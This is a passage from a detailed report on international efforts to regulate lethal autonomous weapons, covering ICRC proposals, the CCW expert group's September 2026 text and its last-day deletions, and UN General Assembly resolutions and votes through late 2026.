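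The ICRC would prefer states to act before such evidence exists. It also expects that these weapons, if armies develop them, could spread to policing, where human rights law sets a stricter standard. In war, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who poses no immediate threat, whereas police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC argues that a machine that fires at whoever matches a profile does not assess whether force meets that standard, so its use in law enforcement would probably be unlawful.

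Armed groups and criminals could also acquire or adapt the weapons, which the ICRC says can be relatively cheap and easy to build. *The machines must not choose who dies*, an August 2026 guest post on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, warned that automated force would most harm those least able to build or resist it.

### What "unpredictable" means

The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons rests on an existing rule that armies may not use weapons they cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict is "tantamount to blind firing".

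A weapon can be unpredictable because of its design. Its software may be too opaque for anyone to explain its choice of targets, or it may keep learning after launch and change what it responds to. Members of a swarm may also react to one another in ways nobody planned. Even a well-understood weapon can be unpredictable if its user does not know what else in the area might match the target profile.

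The weak point in the ICRC's definition is the word "sufficiently", which sets no threshold. An expert told Defense One in 2021 that states would soon argue over what counts as unpredictable if they took up the recommendations. The ICRC has since said that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". They must understand its sensors, its target profile and its likely effects where they plan to use it, including the risk of error. A weapon reviewer can determine from these requirements what to examine, but not how much uncertainty to accept.

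A single figure for each weapon would not work well either. Suppose a munition wrongly matches one in every hundred civilian vehicles it scans, and each error is independent. The chance of at least one false match is about 2 per cent if it scans two civilian vehicles in a desert, and about 87 per cent if it scans 200 on the edge of a town. The ICRC therefore has good reason to apply the test to the circumstances of use as well as the design. States could still agree on how much risk is acceptable in one attack; otherwise, each government will decide for itself.

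It is also unclear how much machine learning the ban would cover. The 2023 ICRC appeal describes machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That fits a system that learns during its mission, but not an image classifier that engineers train, test and then freeze before launch. The ICRC's later position paper says only that weapons incorporating machine learning are "likely" to have unpredictable effects. A government could argue that its frozen classifier falls outside the ban, and a critic could use the same definition to argue the opposite, because nobody can explain what the classifier has learned to detect.

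### Supervision and deactivation

The ICRC concludes from the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack that designers must enable users to monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene and switch it off in time. In 2019 it pointed out that industry already applies strict standards to factory robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars, which must allow human intervention and deactivation or have a fail-safe.

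By December 2025 the ICRC had qualified its position, saying that armies must ensure supervision and deactivation "to the maximum extent feasible". Where this is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose for which the army launched it. The idea dates back at least to a 1907 treaty on sea mines, which required certain mines to become harmless when their user lost control of them.

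The qualification makes the proposal more practical but weaker. An army that expects jamming can say that a reliable abort link is not feasible and fit a timer instead. The timer limits how long the weapon can do harm, but nobody can call off a strike before the time runs out.

| Weapon | How the ICRC's proposals would apply |
|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while an operator watches | Permitted |
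| Radar-hunting munition over empty desert | Permitted for a short search of a small area; must destroy or neutralise itself if nobody can switch it off |
| The same munition over a town | Ruled out because civilians are present |
| Munition that searches for buses or lorries | Ruled out because its targets are not military by nature |
| Sentry gun that detects people and fires by itself | Banned |

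### From the joint appeals to December 2026

The ICRC's main demands have changed little since 2021, but it has pressed them with increasing urgency. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called on states to negotiate and conclude a treaty by 2026. They described the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that we must not cross".

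In its December 2025 position paper, the ICRC set out the legal case in detail. It presents its recommendations as grounded in existing law and says that a rigorous national weapon review should already lead to many of the same limits. A government that opposes a treaty could therefore reply that states only need to apply the law they have. The ICRC answers that states disagree about what existing law requires, so a common text would give designers and commanders certainty. This answer is persuasive because states cannot even agree on when an attack begins. The ICRC adds that existing law does not resolve all the ethical and humanitarian concerns.

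On 25 August 2026, with the deadline approaching and no negotiations under way, Spoljaric and Guterres made a second appeal. In the text the ICRC published, they warned that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing the line they had described in 2023. They urged states to use the Review Conference in November to begin negotiations.

The expert group began its final session six days later. In its working paper for the session, the ICRC called the draft text a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations and asked states to preserve several parts of it. These included the characterisation of the weapons, the measures for human judgement and control, the testing requirements, and a ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC also proposed two insertions:

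- A ban on developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The first part closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second would cover a camera system that recognises human figures from a distance.
- A restriction to military objectives by nature. The chair's drafts had contained this as recently as December 2025, but it had disappeared by the time the draft report came out in July.

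The ICRC was prepared to start negotiations from a text without either provision and add them later. This was realistic under the consensus rule, but it allowed states to praise the ICRC's support for the text while ignoring its objections. The text the group adopted on 4 September contains no anti-personnel ban.

After the Review Conference in November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. JURIST reported that the ICRC again called for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". A few days later, Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council on the subject, in a speech whose title demanded that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

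On 3 December 2026, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* called on states to "revisit" a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The expert group's new two-year mandate gives supporters of the ban another chance to propose it.

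## The text agreed by the expert group in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a report that describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and requires human control over its use. The text is weaker than the draft the same governments were discussing the day before. The ICRC had endorsed a July draft that still contained several of the provisions dropped in September.

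### From the rolling text to the report

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" at the group's second session of 2024, combining proposals that governments had made earlier that year. In den Bosch revised it repeatedly over 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones, according to the chair's own account in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the week after adoption. Four versions show how the provisions on human control changed:

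- The rolling text of 18 December 2025, which has five parts. The third contains the prohibitions and the rules on human control.
- The draft report that In den Bosch circulated on 7 July 2026, which turned the rolling text into numbered paragraphs.
- A revised draft of 3 September, the fourth day of the final session.
- The report adopted on 4 September, with the UN document number CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

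None of the drafts was binding. The expert group, which UN documents call the CCW GGE on LAWS, stated at the top of the December version that no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did. A government could therefore accept a paragraph for two years and still reject it on the last evening.

Much of the evidence for the last two days comes from UN speech-recognition transcripts, which contain errors. One transcript has In den Bosch apparently describing a requirement of "controlling human judgment", which would mean almost the opposite of what the group agreed. This is evidently a mistake, because the phrase later in the same sentence is "control and human judgment", and Greece and Turkey used those words too.

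### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report determines which weapons the rest of the text covers. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target with fatal results, without intervention by its operator (quoted in Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The group calls this a characterisation rather than a definition, and states remain free to revise it.

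On the last evening the chair, In den Bosch, recorded how the group had understood the paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. Some delegations had proposed wording based on purpose or function, but the group did not adopt it. Such wording could have let a navy exempt a ship's gun because it was designed to stop missiles, even if it could also shoot down a piloted aircraft.

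Because the test is what a weapon can do, an army cannot take it out of the category by changing its settings. On the chair's reading, a Patriot battery would be a lethal autonomous weapon system even in semi-automatic mode, because it can also fire by itself. The "in the loop" and "on the loop" labels instead depend on the mode the crew has selected.

A subparagraph deals with targets that people choose in advance. Under its first sentence, which concerns "a set of potential targets" or their characteristics, a system is still a lethal autonomous weapon if people specify only a category, such as a type of radar, and the system selects which objects in that category to attack. The second sentence concerns a "specific group of targets", which the chair, In den Bosch, explained as a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they had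 identified. By implication, a system that can attack only what people have picked out in this way falls outside the characterisation.

Suppose a drone pilot in Ukraine marks a tank on the screen, and the drone then loses its radio link and steers itself into the tank. Nobody can call the drone back after the link is lost. But if its software can only follow the marked object, it is not a lethal autonomous weapon system under paragraph 25, because the pilot identified and selected the target and the drone only completed the attack.

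Now suppose the same drone can search for another tank if smoke hides the first. It can identify, select and engage a target by itself, so it appears to fall within the characterisation even on a flight without smoke. A government might object that the pilot chose a specific target on that flight. In den Bosch said that the two sentences should be read together and consistently. He also said that capability governs the whole paragraph, which suggests that the drone's capability still counts when a pilot chooses the target. However, he did not discuss a drone with both functions, and an army that uses thousands of them has a strong reason to prefer a reading that excludes them on flights where the pilot chooses the target.

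A software update could therefore move a drone into the category without changing anything visible. Governments would have to inspect the software, or trust one another's descriptions of it, to know which drones the text covers.

The phrase "specific group of targets" also resembles the "specific target groups" in the American directive, and may cause the same difficulty when a tank formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives. The understanding In den Bosch recorded does not specify when the commander's chosen group becomes a class.

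Sari raises a different problem, arguing that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination of components is the weapon. Until June 2026 the drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which implied that a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that helps a missile battery would not count, for instance, because the battery can fire without it. Components that merely "operate together" could form a much looser combination. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a separate program may classify it and any of several launchers may fire, and the parts involved can change from one attack to the next. Sari also argues that equipment which is not itself a weapon might need a legal review because it could contribute to an attack.

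In den Bosch told delegates on 31 August that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided a term that they interpreted in different ways. Sari doubts that the two phrases mean the same, with some reason, because engineers integrate components on purpose, while components can operate together without being designed to. The broader wording may still be useful, because a program that directs many drones could count as part of the weapon under paragraph 25, whereas the American directive may not cover it.

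The ICRC had asked states not to weaken the characterisation. Its August working paper called the July version "workable and principled" and the foundation for all the later provisions (ICRC, 2026). The agreed text largely met this request, since its emphasis on capability keeps the scope wide.

### The control requirement and its measures

The December rolling text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the final session, delegates were discussing "control and human judgment" instead. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch asked that "human" be linked to both nouns. Greece also preferred the original wording but said it could accept the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

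The new word order avoids the expression "human control", and the United States has long resisted "meaningful human control". Taken alone, "control" could also describe a computer that keeps a weapon within its programmed limits. The change makes little difference to the meaning if the surrounding sentences state that people exercise the control, as Greece believed they do.

The stated purpose also seems to have narrowed. The December text referred to compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Human Rights Watch welcomed similar words in the draft it saw because they left room for human rights law. After adoption, In den Bosch described the purpose as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". This wording does not exclude human rights law, which can apply during a war, but it does not address police use of autonomous weapons.

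A list of measures explains how states should ensure this control. In the December version it had five items.

The first was a responsible chain of command and control. A person would have to assess, with "due regard for ethical considerations", the legal obligations, particularly the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets. For the radar-hunting munition, the officer who orders the launch would need to consider what else might give off a matching signal and who might be near it.

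The second measure requires those responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make by itself. The munition easily satisfies this if it searches a five-kilometre square for 20 minutes, attacks only one type of radar and carries one warhead. A reusable drone that carries eight missiles and patrols a whole province would need much tighter programming. The text sets no figures, so each government would still decide how large an area or how many attacks are acceptable.

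The third measure is the most relevant to disobedience. States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through "real-time machine learning". Under this measure, a munition sent to attack one type of radar could not retrain itself to attack another or extend its search from 20 minutes to two hours. This is the closest the group came to a rule against weapons that acquire their own aims, but it covers only changes to the parameters. A system might act against its recorded instructions without changing them.

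In den Bosch replaced "significantly" and similar words with "material" throughout the text, explaining on 3 September that a term such as "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity". Britain had argued that lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with materiality. Applying the word still requires judgement. Switching targets from radars to lorries is plainly a material change, while a slightly different flight path is not. A ten-minute extension of the search might be either, depending on how many civilians are nearby.

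*Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), an analysis of the adopted report, calls for continuing legal review of weapons already in service that have been materially modified. It also finds that the adopted report places few direct obligations on the companies developing the technology. A manufacturer that updates the software of 10,000 drones overnight would thus depend on its government to decide whether the change was material.

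The last two December measures were the deactivation clause and a rule confining the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. That rule was one of the target restrictions that the ICRC wanted states to restore.

### What changed between December and September

The table compares the December text with the drafts delegates discussed in the first days of September and with the text at the end of the session. "No reported deletion" means that the provision was in the draft at the start of the week and that no delegate or journalist reported its deletion.

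| Provision | December 2025 | Early September 2026 | End of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Chair removed it on 3 September | Absent |
| Human control | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Order changed | "Control and human judgment" |
| Responsible chain of command | Included | Included | No reported deletion |
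| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Included | Deleted |
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Included | Included | No reported deletion |
| Changes to the mission by the system itself | Not "significantly" without a person | No "material" change | Kept |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" an automatic mechanism | Included | Unconfirmed |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Absent | Included | Deleted |
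| Understanding of the weapon's effects | Effects "are understood" | Effects "can be understood" | "Can be understood" |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | Reworded to reflect differing national obligations | "Must", subject to each state's own obligations |

Some changes weakened the text, but the wording on legal reviews of new weapons appears to have changed from "should" to "must", at least for states that already have a duty to conduct them. Provisions on predictability were missing in December and returned during 2026, but states then deleted them again.

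The largest loss before the last day was the rule on making and transferring weapons. Under the December text, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, except for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch explained the rule's removal on 3 September, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. The chair therefore removed the paragraph and suggested that it could return if states negotiated an instrument.

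Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted that the text's prohibitions now concern only use. Under these prohibitions, a company could still build an autonomous weapon that no army may lawfully use, and a government could sell it. Armenia had also wanted the text to address the risk that buyers would divert such weapons to others. A treaty would need more than the old paragraph, however. Ukraine asked whether that paragraph was meant to match the absolute bans in treaties on weapons of mass destruction, and Australia accepted it only on the understanding that negotiators would work out the exceptions later.

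The change from "are understood" to "can be understood" is smaller but may matter as much in practice. In den Bosch made it because understanding is difficult to ensure. That is true, but an army could satisfy the new wording with a weapon whose effects a specialist could explain, even if the crew firing it did not understand them. The philosophers' "tracing" condition requires that someone in the chain of command actually understand them.

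### Did the deactivation clause survive?

Under the December clause, states should ensure that these weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a designer could give a weapon an abort command, a timer, or both.

A version of the clause was still in the draft when the final session began. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the measures that states should keep. This summary does not mention self-destruction, so it is unclear whether the draft had changed or the speaker had shortened the clause.

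When the chair, In den Bosch, went through the main changes on 3 September, he announced the removal of the paragraph on manufacture but did not mention removing the deactivation clause. On the last evening Turkey referred to the rule on mission parameters as item D of the list, the letter the deactivation clause had in December. This is consistent with the clause still being in the list, because the chair had split an earlier item in two the day before, which would have moved the mission-parameters rule from C to D and deactivation from D to E.

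The accounts of the last-day deletions do not mention the clause either. But they give only examples, and nobody who spoke publicly that evening or at the following week's meeting is on record as saying that the clause remained. The evidence suggests that the clause survived but does not establish it. This can be checked against the measures in paragraph 36 of the adopted report.

If the clause survived with its December wording, the radar-hunting munition would comply by destroying itself after 20 minutes, even if nobody could stop it when a school bus pulled up beside the radar in the nineteenth minute. The clause was also introduced by "should", so a government that fitted neither an abort command nor a timer would be ignoring a recommendation rather than breaking a rule.

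One argument for allowing the choice is that a timer still works when the enemy jams radio commands. Another is that requiring both would rule out small, cheap munitions that have no radio receiver. But the ICRC's proposal makes deactivation by a person the rule and a timer the fallback, whereas "and/or" gives them equal status. An army with a working radio link could therefore leave out the abort command and still comply.

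### The last day

On 3 September most governments seemed close to accepting the revised draft. South Korea said the group had reached its destination, and Canada and France could accept the text as it stood. Others warned against further cuts. Belgium said that "the only way to build from here is up", and Switzerland called the draft a "minimum substantive basis" and said that more deletions would jeopardize the whole package.

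The United States and Russia were polite about the draft but wanted more changes. Russia called it "another step in the right direction" that still needed "fine-tuning". The American delegate described the remaining work as technical, and said the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear what was not law. In den Bosch replied with the French advice *pas trop de zèle* ("not too much zeal").

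But the next day, Friday 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the United States and Russia had put agreement in doubt. That evening In den Bosch suspended the formal meeting, "stopped the clock" (a device that lets diplomats continue past a deadline) and asked delegates to return at half past seven to finish the report.

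Three weeks later The Washington Post described what had happened out of public view, drawing on three people familiar with the negotiations and on documents it had reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) recounts that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively during the final 15 hours. Tan adds in Xinhua's summary that this happened in a closed session, after the UN cameras had been switched off and civil society observers had left. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly double the number of diplomats in other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. One of the newspaper's sources compared the process to death by a thousand paper cuts, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію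 щодо військового ШІ* (2026).

The newspaper reported three main deletions: the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, the reference to ethical considerations, and human review of targets that AI had selected. The drafts and transcripts support the first two claims well but the third only in part.

#### "Predictable" and "reliable"

These words were in the draft that week. Another United Nations transcript records that Mexico, Peru and Ukraine supported them in a debate shortly before the chair's revision. Ukraine argued that any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon, so the sentence reflected "ordinary common sense". On 3 September In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard such words as agreed terms in humanitarian law, but kept them with further explanation because they mattered to many others. Armenia welcomed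 the draft's safeguards on reliability the same day. The deletion must therefore have come later, as the newspaper reported.

States other than the United States and Russia also had doubts about the wording. The United Arab Emirates had asked what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. Australia, France and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Britain also proposed "sufficiently", and pointed out that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing how an AI system reached its output, not to finding the person responsible. These were requests to improve the sentence, and adding a qualifier such as "adequately" would have met most of them without deleting it.

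The American argument about legal accuracy has some force. Humanitarian law has no separate rule that a weapon must be predictable, and a text that mixes law with good practice could mislead officers about what binds them. However, the December text had already used "should" for most measures on testing and training, to show that they were not existing duties. The group could have used "should" for predictability too.

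#### Ethical considerations

The December text and the draft that Human Rights Watch described on 1 September both mentioned ethical considerations alongside legal ones in the measure on the chain of command. This wording did not specify what a commander should conclude, but it implied that a lawful attack might still raise a moral question, such as whether a machine should choose which soldiers to kill. Without it, readers can more easily take legal compliance to be the only purpose of human control.

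#### Human review of targets

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes the deleted provision as "a requirement for humans to review targets selected by artificial intelligence", and the Xinhua account places this review before the strike. The closest provision in the December text was weaker. It was the human assessment of legal obligations, with particular attention to the *effects* of the identification, selection and engagement functions. An officer could carry out that assessment before launch, without seeing any individual target.

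A duty to review every target before each strike would also have fit poorly with the rest of the text, because a weapon that waits for such a review does not operate without human intervention. States might have added stronger language during the summer. More likely, the newspaper was describing the loss of some form of the human assessment, and short news summaries made it sound like a person approving each attack. That loss would still matter, because the assessment was the part of the text that most clearly assigned a task to a person.

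The paragraph numbers also show that the text changed after 3 September. The paragraph on legal reviews was number 39 in the draft under debate, 38 in the revised version and 37 when Turkey referred to it on the last evening. The number first dropped because In den Bosch removed the rule on manufacture. The second drop means that another paragraph was removed or merged with a neighbouring one within about a day and a half. The rule on mission parameters moved from 37D to 36D at the same time, so the second drop is unlikely to be a transcription error.

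Austria's account a week later is consistent with the newspaper's. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, by a few delegations it did not name. Some retellings overstate what happened. InternetUA, for example, accused Russia and the United States in a headline of sabotaging a convention, but the group had no mandate to negotiate one, as France and Portugal both reminded it that week.

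The governments that had warned against further deletions accepted them anyway. Under the consensus rule, refusing would probably have ended three years of work without an agreed text, and supporters of a treaty could hope to restore the deleted provisions later. The United States and Russia had less to lose than Austria or Brazil if the talks failed, which gave them more bargaining power in the last hours.

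### What states said they had agreed to

Turkey used the last evening to record in detail how it understood the text, and asked for its statement to appear in the record and on the convention's website. In den Bosch agreed. Its main points were:

- The text creates no new legal obligations, and the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.
- Where the text uses "must", it reflects duties a state already has. For a state outside the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, such as Turkey, it does not import the protocol's rules.
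- "Control and human judgment" is not a new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.
- The rule on mission parameters allows a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, including to navigate and to protect itself.
- States do not have to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

A statement of this kind does not alter the text for anyone else, but it shows how little a government may believe it has accepted. Under the text, for example, states "must" conduct legal reviews. That duty comes from the 1977 protocol, so on Turkey's reading the word "must" adds nothing to its existing obligations. Ukraine had argued earlier in the week for the opposite approach, in which the text would help develop an emerging standard for all states, including those that had not joined the protocol.

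Turkey's point about constant control is easier to defend. Few delegations asked for an operator to steer a weapon throughout its flight, and a system that could do nothing without human input would not be autonomous. The point about self-protection is harder to assess. A drone can dodge an incoming missile without harming anyone, but one that fires back selects a target, and someone would have to decide in advance how far its permission to fire extends.

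At the preparatory meeting the following week, Russia welcomed the report and said it hoped the Review Conference would endorse it. It also repeated that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of human control. Russia evidently considered this position compatible with the text it had just accepted, a reading under which the listed measures are only suggestions.

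Treaty supporters could have read the same paragraphs differently. Austria told the meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Neither side has to accept the other's reading, because there is no court or binding text to settle the disagreement.

### A milestone or a disappointment?

In den Bosch, the chair, called the agreed elements "a monumental result". He stressed that states had moved from stating political positions to discussing law, operations and technology in detail, and that no delegation had obtained the outcome it preferred. Britain described the report as a significant milestone, and China welcomed it. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus. That figure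 includes every member of the convention, whether or not it spoke in favour.

Austria found the outcome "quite below our expectations", but added that the common understanding on core elements was "no minor feat". *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. A week earlier, Human Rights Watch had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and had warned that "anything less would undo the progress" of 12 years.

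These judgements differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. In May 2023 the group had said little more than that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with the law. The 2026 report is a considerable advance on that, because in it the group described the weapons in question, asked states to keep people in control of them, and included a specific rule against systems that change their own missions. The report compares much less well with the draft of 3 September, because within about a day the text lost provisions that most speakers had wanted to keep.

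The second comparison matters more for a future treaty. Delegations that want to restore "predictable" or "ethical considerations" will have to persuade the governments that removed them, and those governments can now point to a consensus text without the words. The group left room for such changes by recommending that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide, again by consensus, how the group's work should continue.

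## The General Assembly resolutions since 2023

Since 2023, supporters of a treaty have also argued for one in the UN General Assembly in New York. In Geneva in September 2026, a few governments removed wording that most others wanted to keep, but they cannot do this in the General Assembly.

The Assembly decides by majority vote, and all 193 UN members can take part, including more than 60 that have not joined the CCW. But its resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations. It can ask the Secretary-General for a report, hold a meeting or urge the CCW's parties to act, but it cannot oblige the United States or Russia to give up a weapon.

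Governments vote on each text twice, first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, and then in the full Assembly, or "plenary", usually in December. The totals differ partly because some delegations miss one of the votes. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Text | Main request | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
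| Resolution 78/241 | That the Secretary-General collect views and write a report | 164–5–8 (1 November 2023) | 152–4–11 (22 December 2023) |
| Resolution 79/62 | Consultations in New York, open to all states | 161–3–13 (5 November 2024) | 166–3–15 (2 December 2024) |
| Resolution 80/57 | That the CCW's parties work towards completing the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 (6 November 2025) | 164–6–7 (1 December 2025) |
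| Draft L.37 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" | 163–5–9 (29 October 2026) | Apparently no vote by early December 2026 |

### 2023: a request for views

The first resolution required very little of governments. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on the weapons, including "the role of humans in the use of force", and to report back within a year. It also invited views from the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry. The Assembly wanted states to address the subject "in particular through" the expert group in Geneva, and did not set up rival talks.

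Russia voted against it anyway. Its delegate told the committee that the expert group was "the only and best forum" and that the sponsors aimed to undermine it, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Russia can block any decision in the expert group, so it had an interest in keeping the subject there. But many supporters did want more than a report. Less than two weeks after the plenary vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) urged the countries that had voted in favour to promote negotiations on a treaty.

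The UN General Assembly's roll call shows that Belarus, India and Mali also voted against the resolution in the plenary. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were among the 11 that abstained. Iran gave several reasons in committee, including the text's definition and scope, according to the meeting summary by the United Nations (2023).

The United States, Britain, France, South Korea and Ukraine voted in favour. American officials had said earlier that year that a treaty would be premature, so voting for this resolution did not necessarily mean supporting new law.

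### The Secretary-General's report and the 2026 target

António Guterres published the report in the summer of 2024, with the views of more than 70 countries, some of them in joint submissions. In it, Guterres repeated a recommendation from a 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026. They would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and would regulate all the others. (The joint appeals with the ICRC set the same date.)

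Read literally, the recommended ban covers only weapons that both operate without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully. A munition that homes in on radar, with no link for an operator to abort the attack, would be regulated rather than banned if an army could use it lawfully over an empty desert. "Oversight" is also looser than "control".

Campaigners could use the target date to press governments, and Stop Killer Robots (2024) cited it in a speech to the Assembly that October. But states had never accepted it as a deadline. In their 2025 resolution, members noted Guterres's calls for negotiations on a binding instrument but left out the date. They also noted his remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction", which governments on either side of the debate could quote.

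States missed the target. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that in a video message to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, Guterres was still urging states to move towards negotiating an instrument.

### 2024: talks in New York

The second resolution went further than the first by bringing states together outside Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* describes it as the first to mandate talks in New York that included all states.

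Russia said after the committee vote that the sponsors were again pursuing an unacceptable goal. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) shows that Russia voted against ten paragraphs as well as the whole text. In the plenary, only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting no, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. India, which had voted no the year before, abstained.

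Six of the 15 abstentions came from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, all of which had voted for the 2023 resolution. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the other five border at least one of the two countries, so they may all have been unwilling to encourage limits on drones they might need. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also decided to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia.

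The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. The opening speakers included Guterres, First Committee chair Maritza Chan of Costa Rica and the ICRC's president. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists separate sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations. The agenda was wider than in Geneva, where humanitarian law dominates and delegates later deleted the reference to ethics. The chair of the expert group briefed the meeting, which gave the two sets of talks some connection.

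The consultations were informal, delegates did not negotiate a text, and the Assembly did not renew them. In one paragraph of the 2025 resolution, members recalled the consultations "with appreciation" and encouraged "further exchanges", but did not schedule any. Fifteen states abstained on that paragraph in the plenary, more than on any other paragraph that was voted on separately.

### 2025 and 2026: pressure on Geneva

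The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". This weakens Russia's complaint about moving the subject out of Geneva, because the Assembly was asking the parties to finish their work there. Russia again voted against the resolution, so the choice of forum cannot have been its only objection.

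The new opponents included Israel, which had abstained in both earlier years, and the United States. Two months earlier Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. American diplomats also objected to much else in the same session. They even requested a vote on the report of the UN's Disarmament Commission, which the committee approved by 168 votes to one, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. The changed American vote may therefore reflect a new attitude to the UN more than a new view of autonomous weapons, particularly as the United States had opposed a treaty all along.

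States can ask for separate votes on individual paragraphs, which can show what they disliked. In the 2025 plenary, the resolution's main request, addressed to the CCW's parties, passed by 138 votes to five, with 14 abstentions. The resolution as a whole received 164 votes in favour and seven abstentions, but 20 more states took part in that vote. At most a handful of governments seem to have voted for the resolution after abstaining on its main request or voting against it.

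The fourth text drops the cautious phrase about "future" negotiations and urges the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for it in committee. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

In the committee's debate earlier that month, Norway had asked for a strong mandate to negotiate "prohibitions and regulations", and Egypt wanted a fixed timeframe. Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with modern threats.

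The resolution does not appear to have reached the plenary by early December. This is not unusual, since the first resolution did not get there until 22 December. No later text has lost its majority between committee and plenary. But the resolution was meant to influence the Review Conference that opened on 16 November. That conference will be over before the plenary votes, and its outcome did not include the word "negotiate".

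### What the texts require of people

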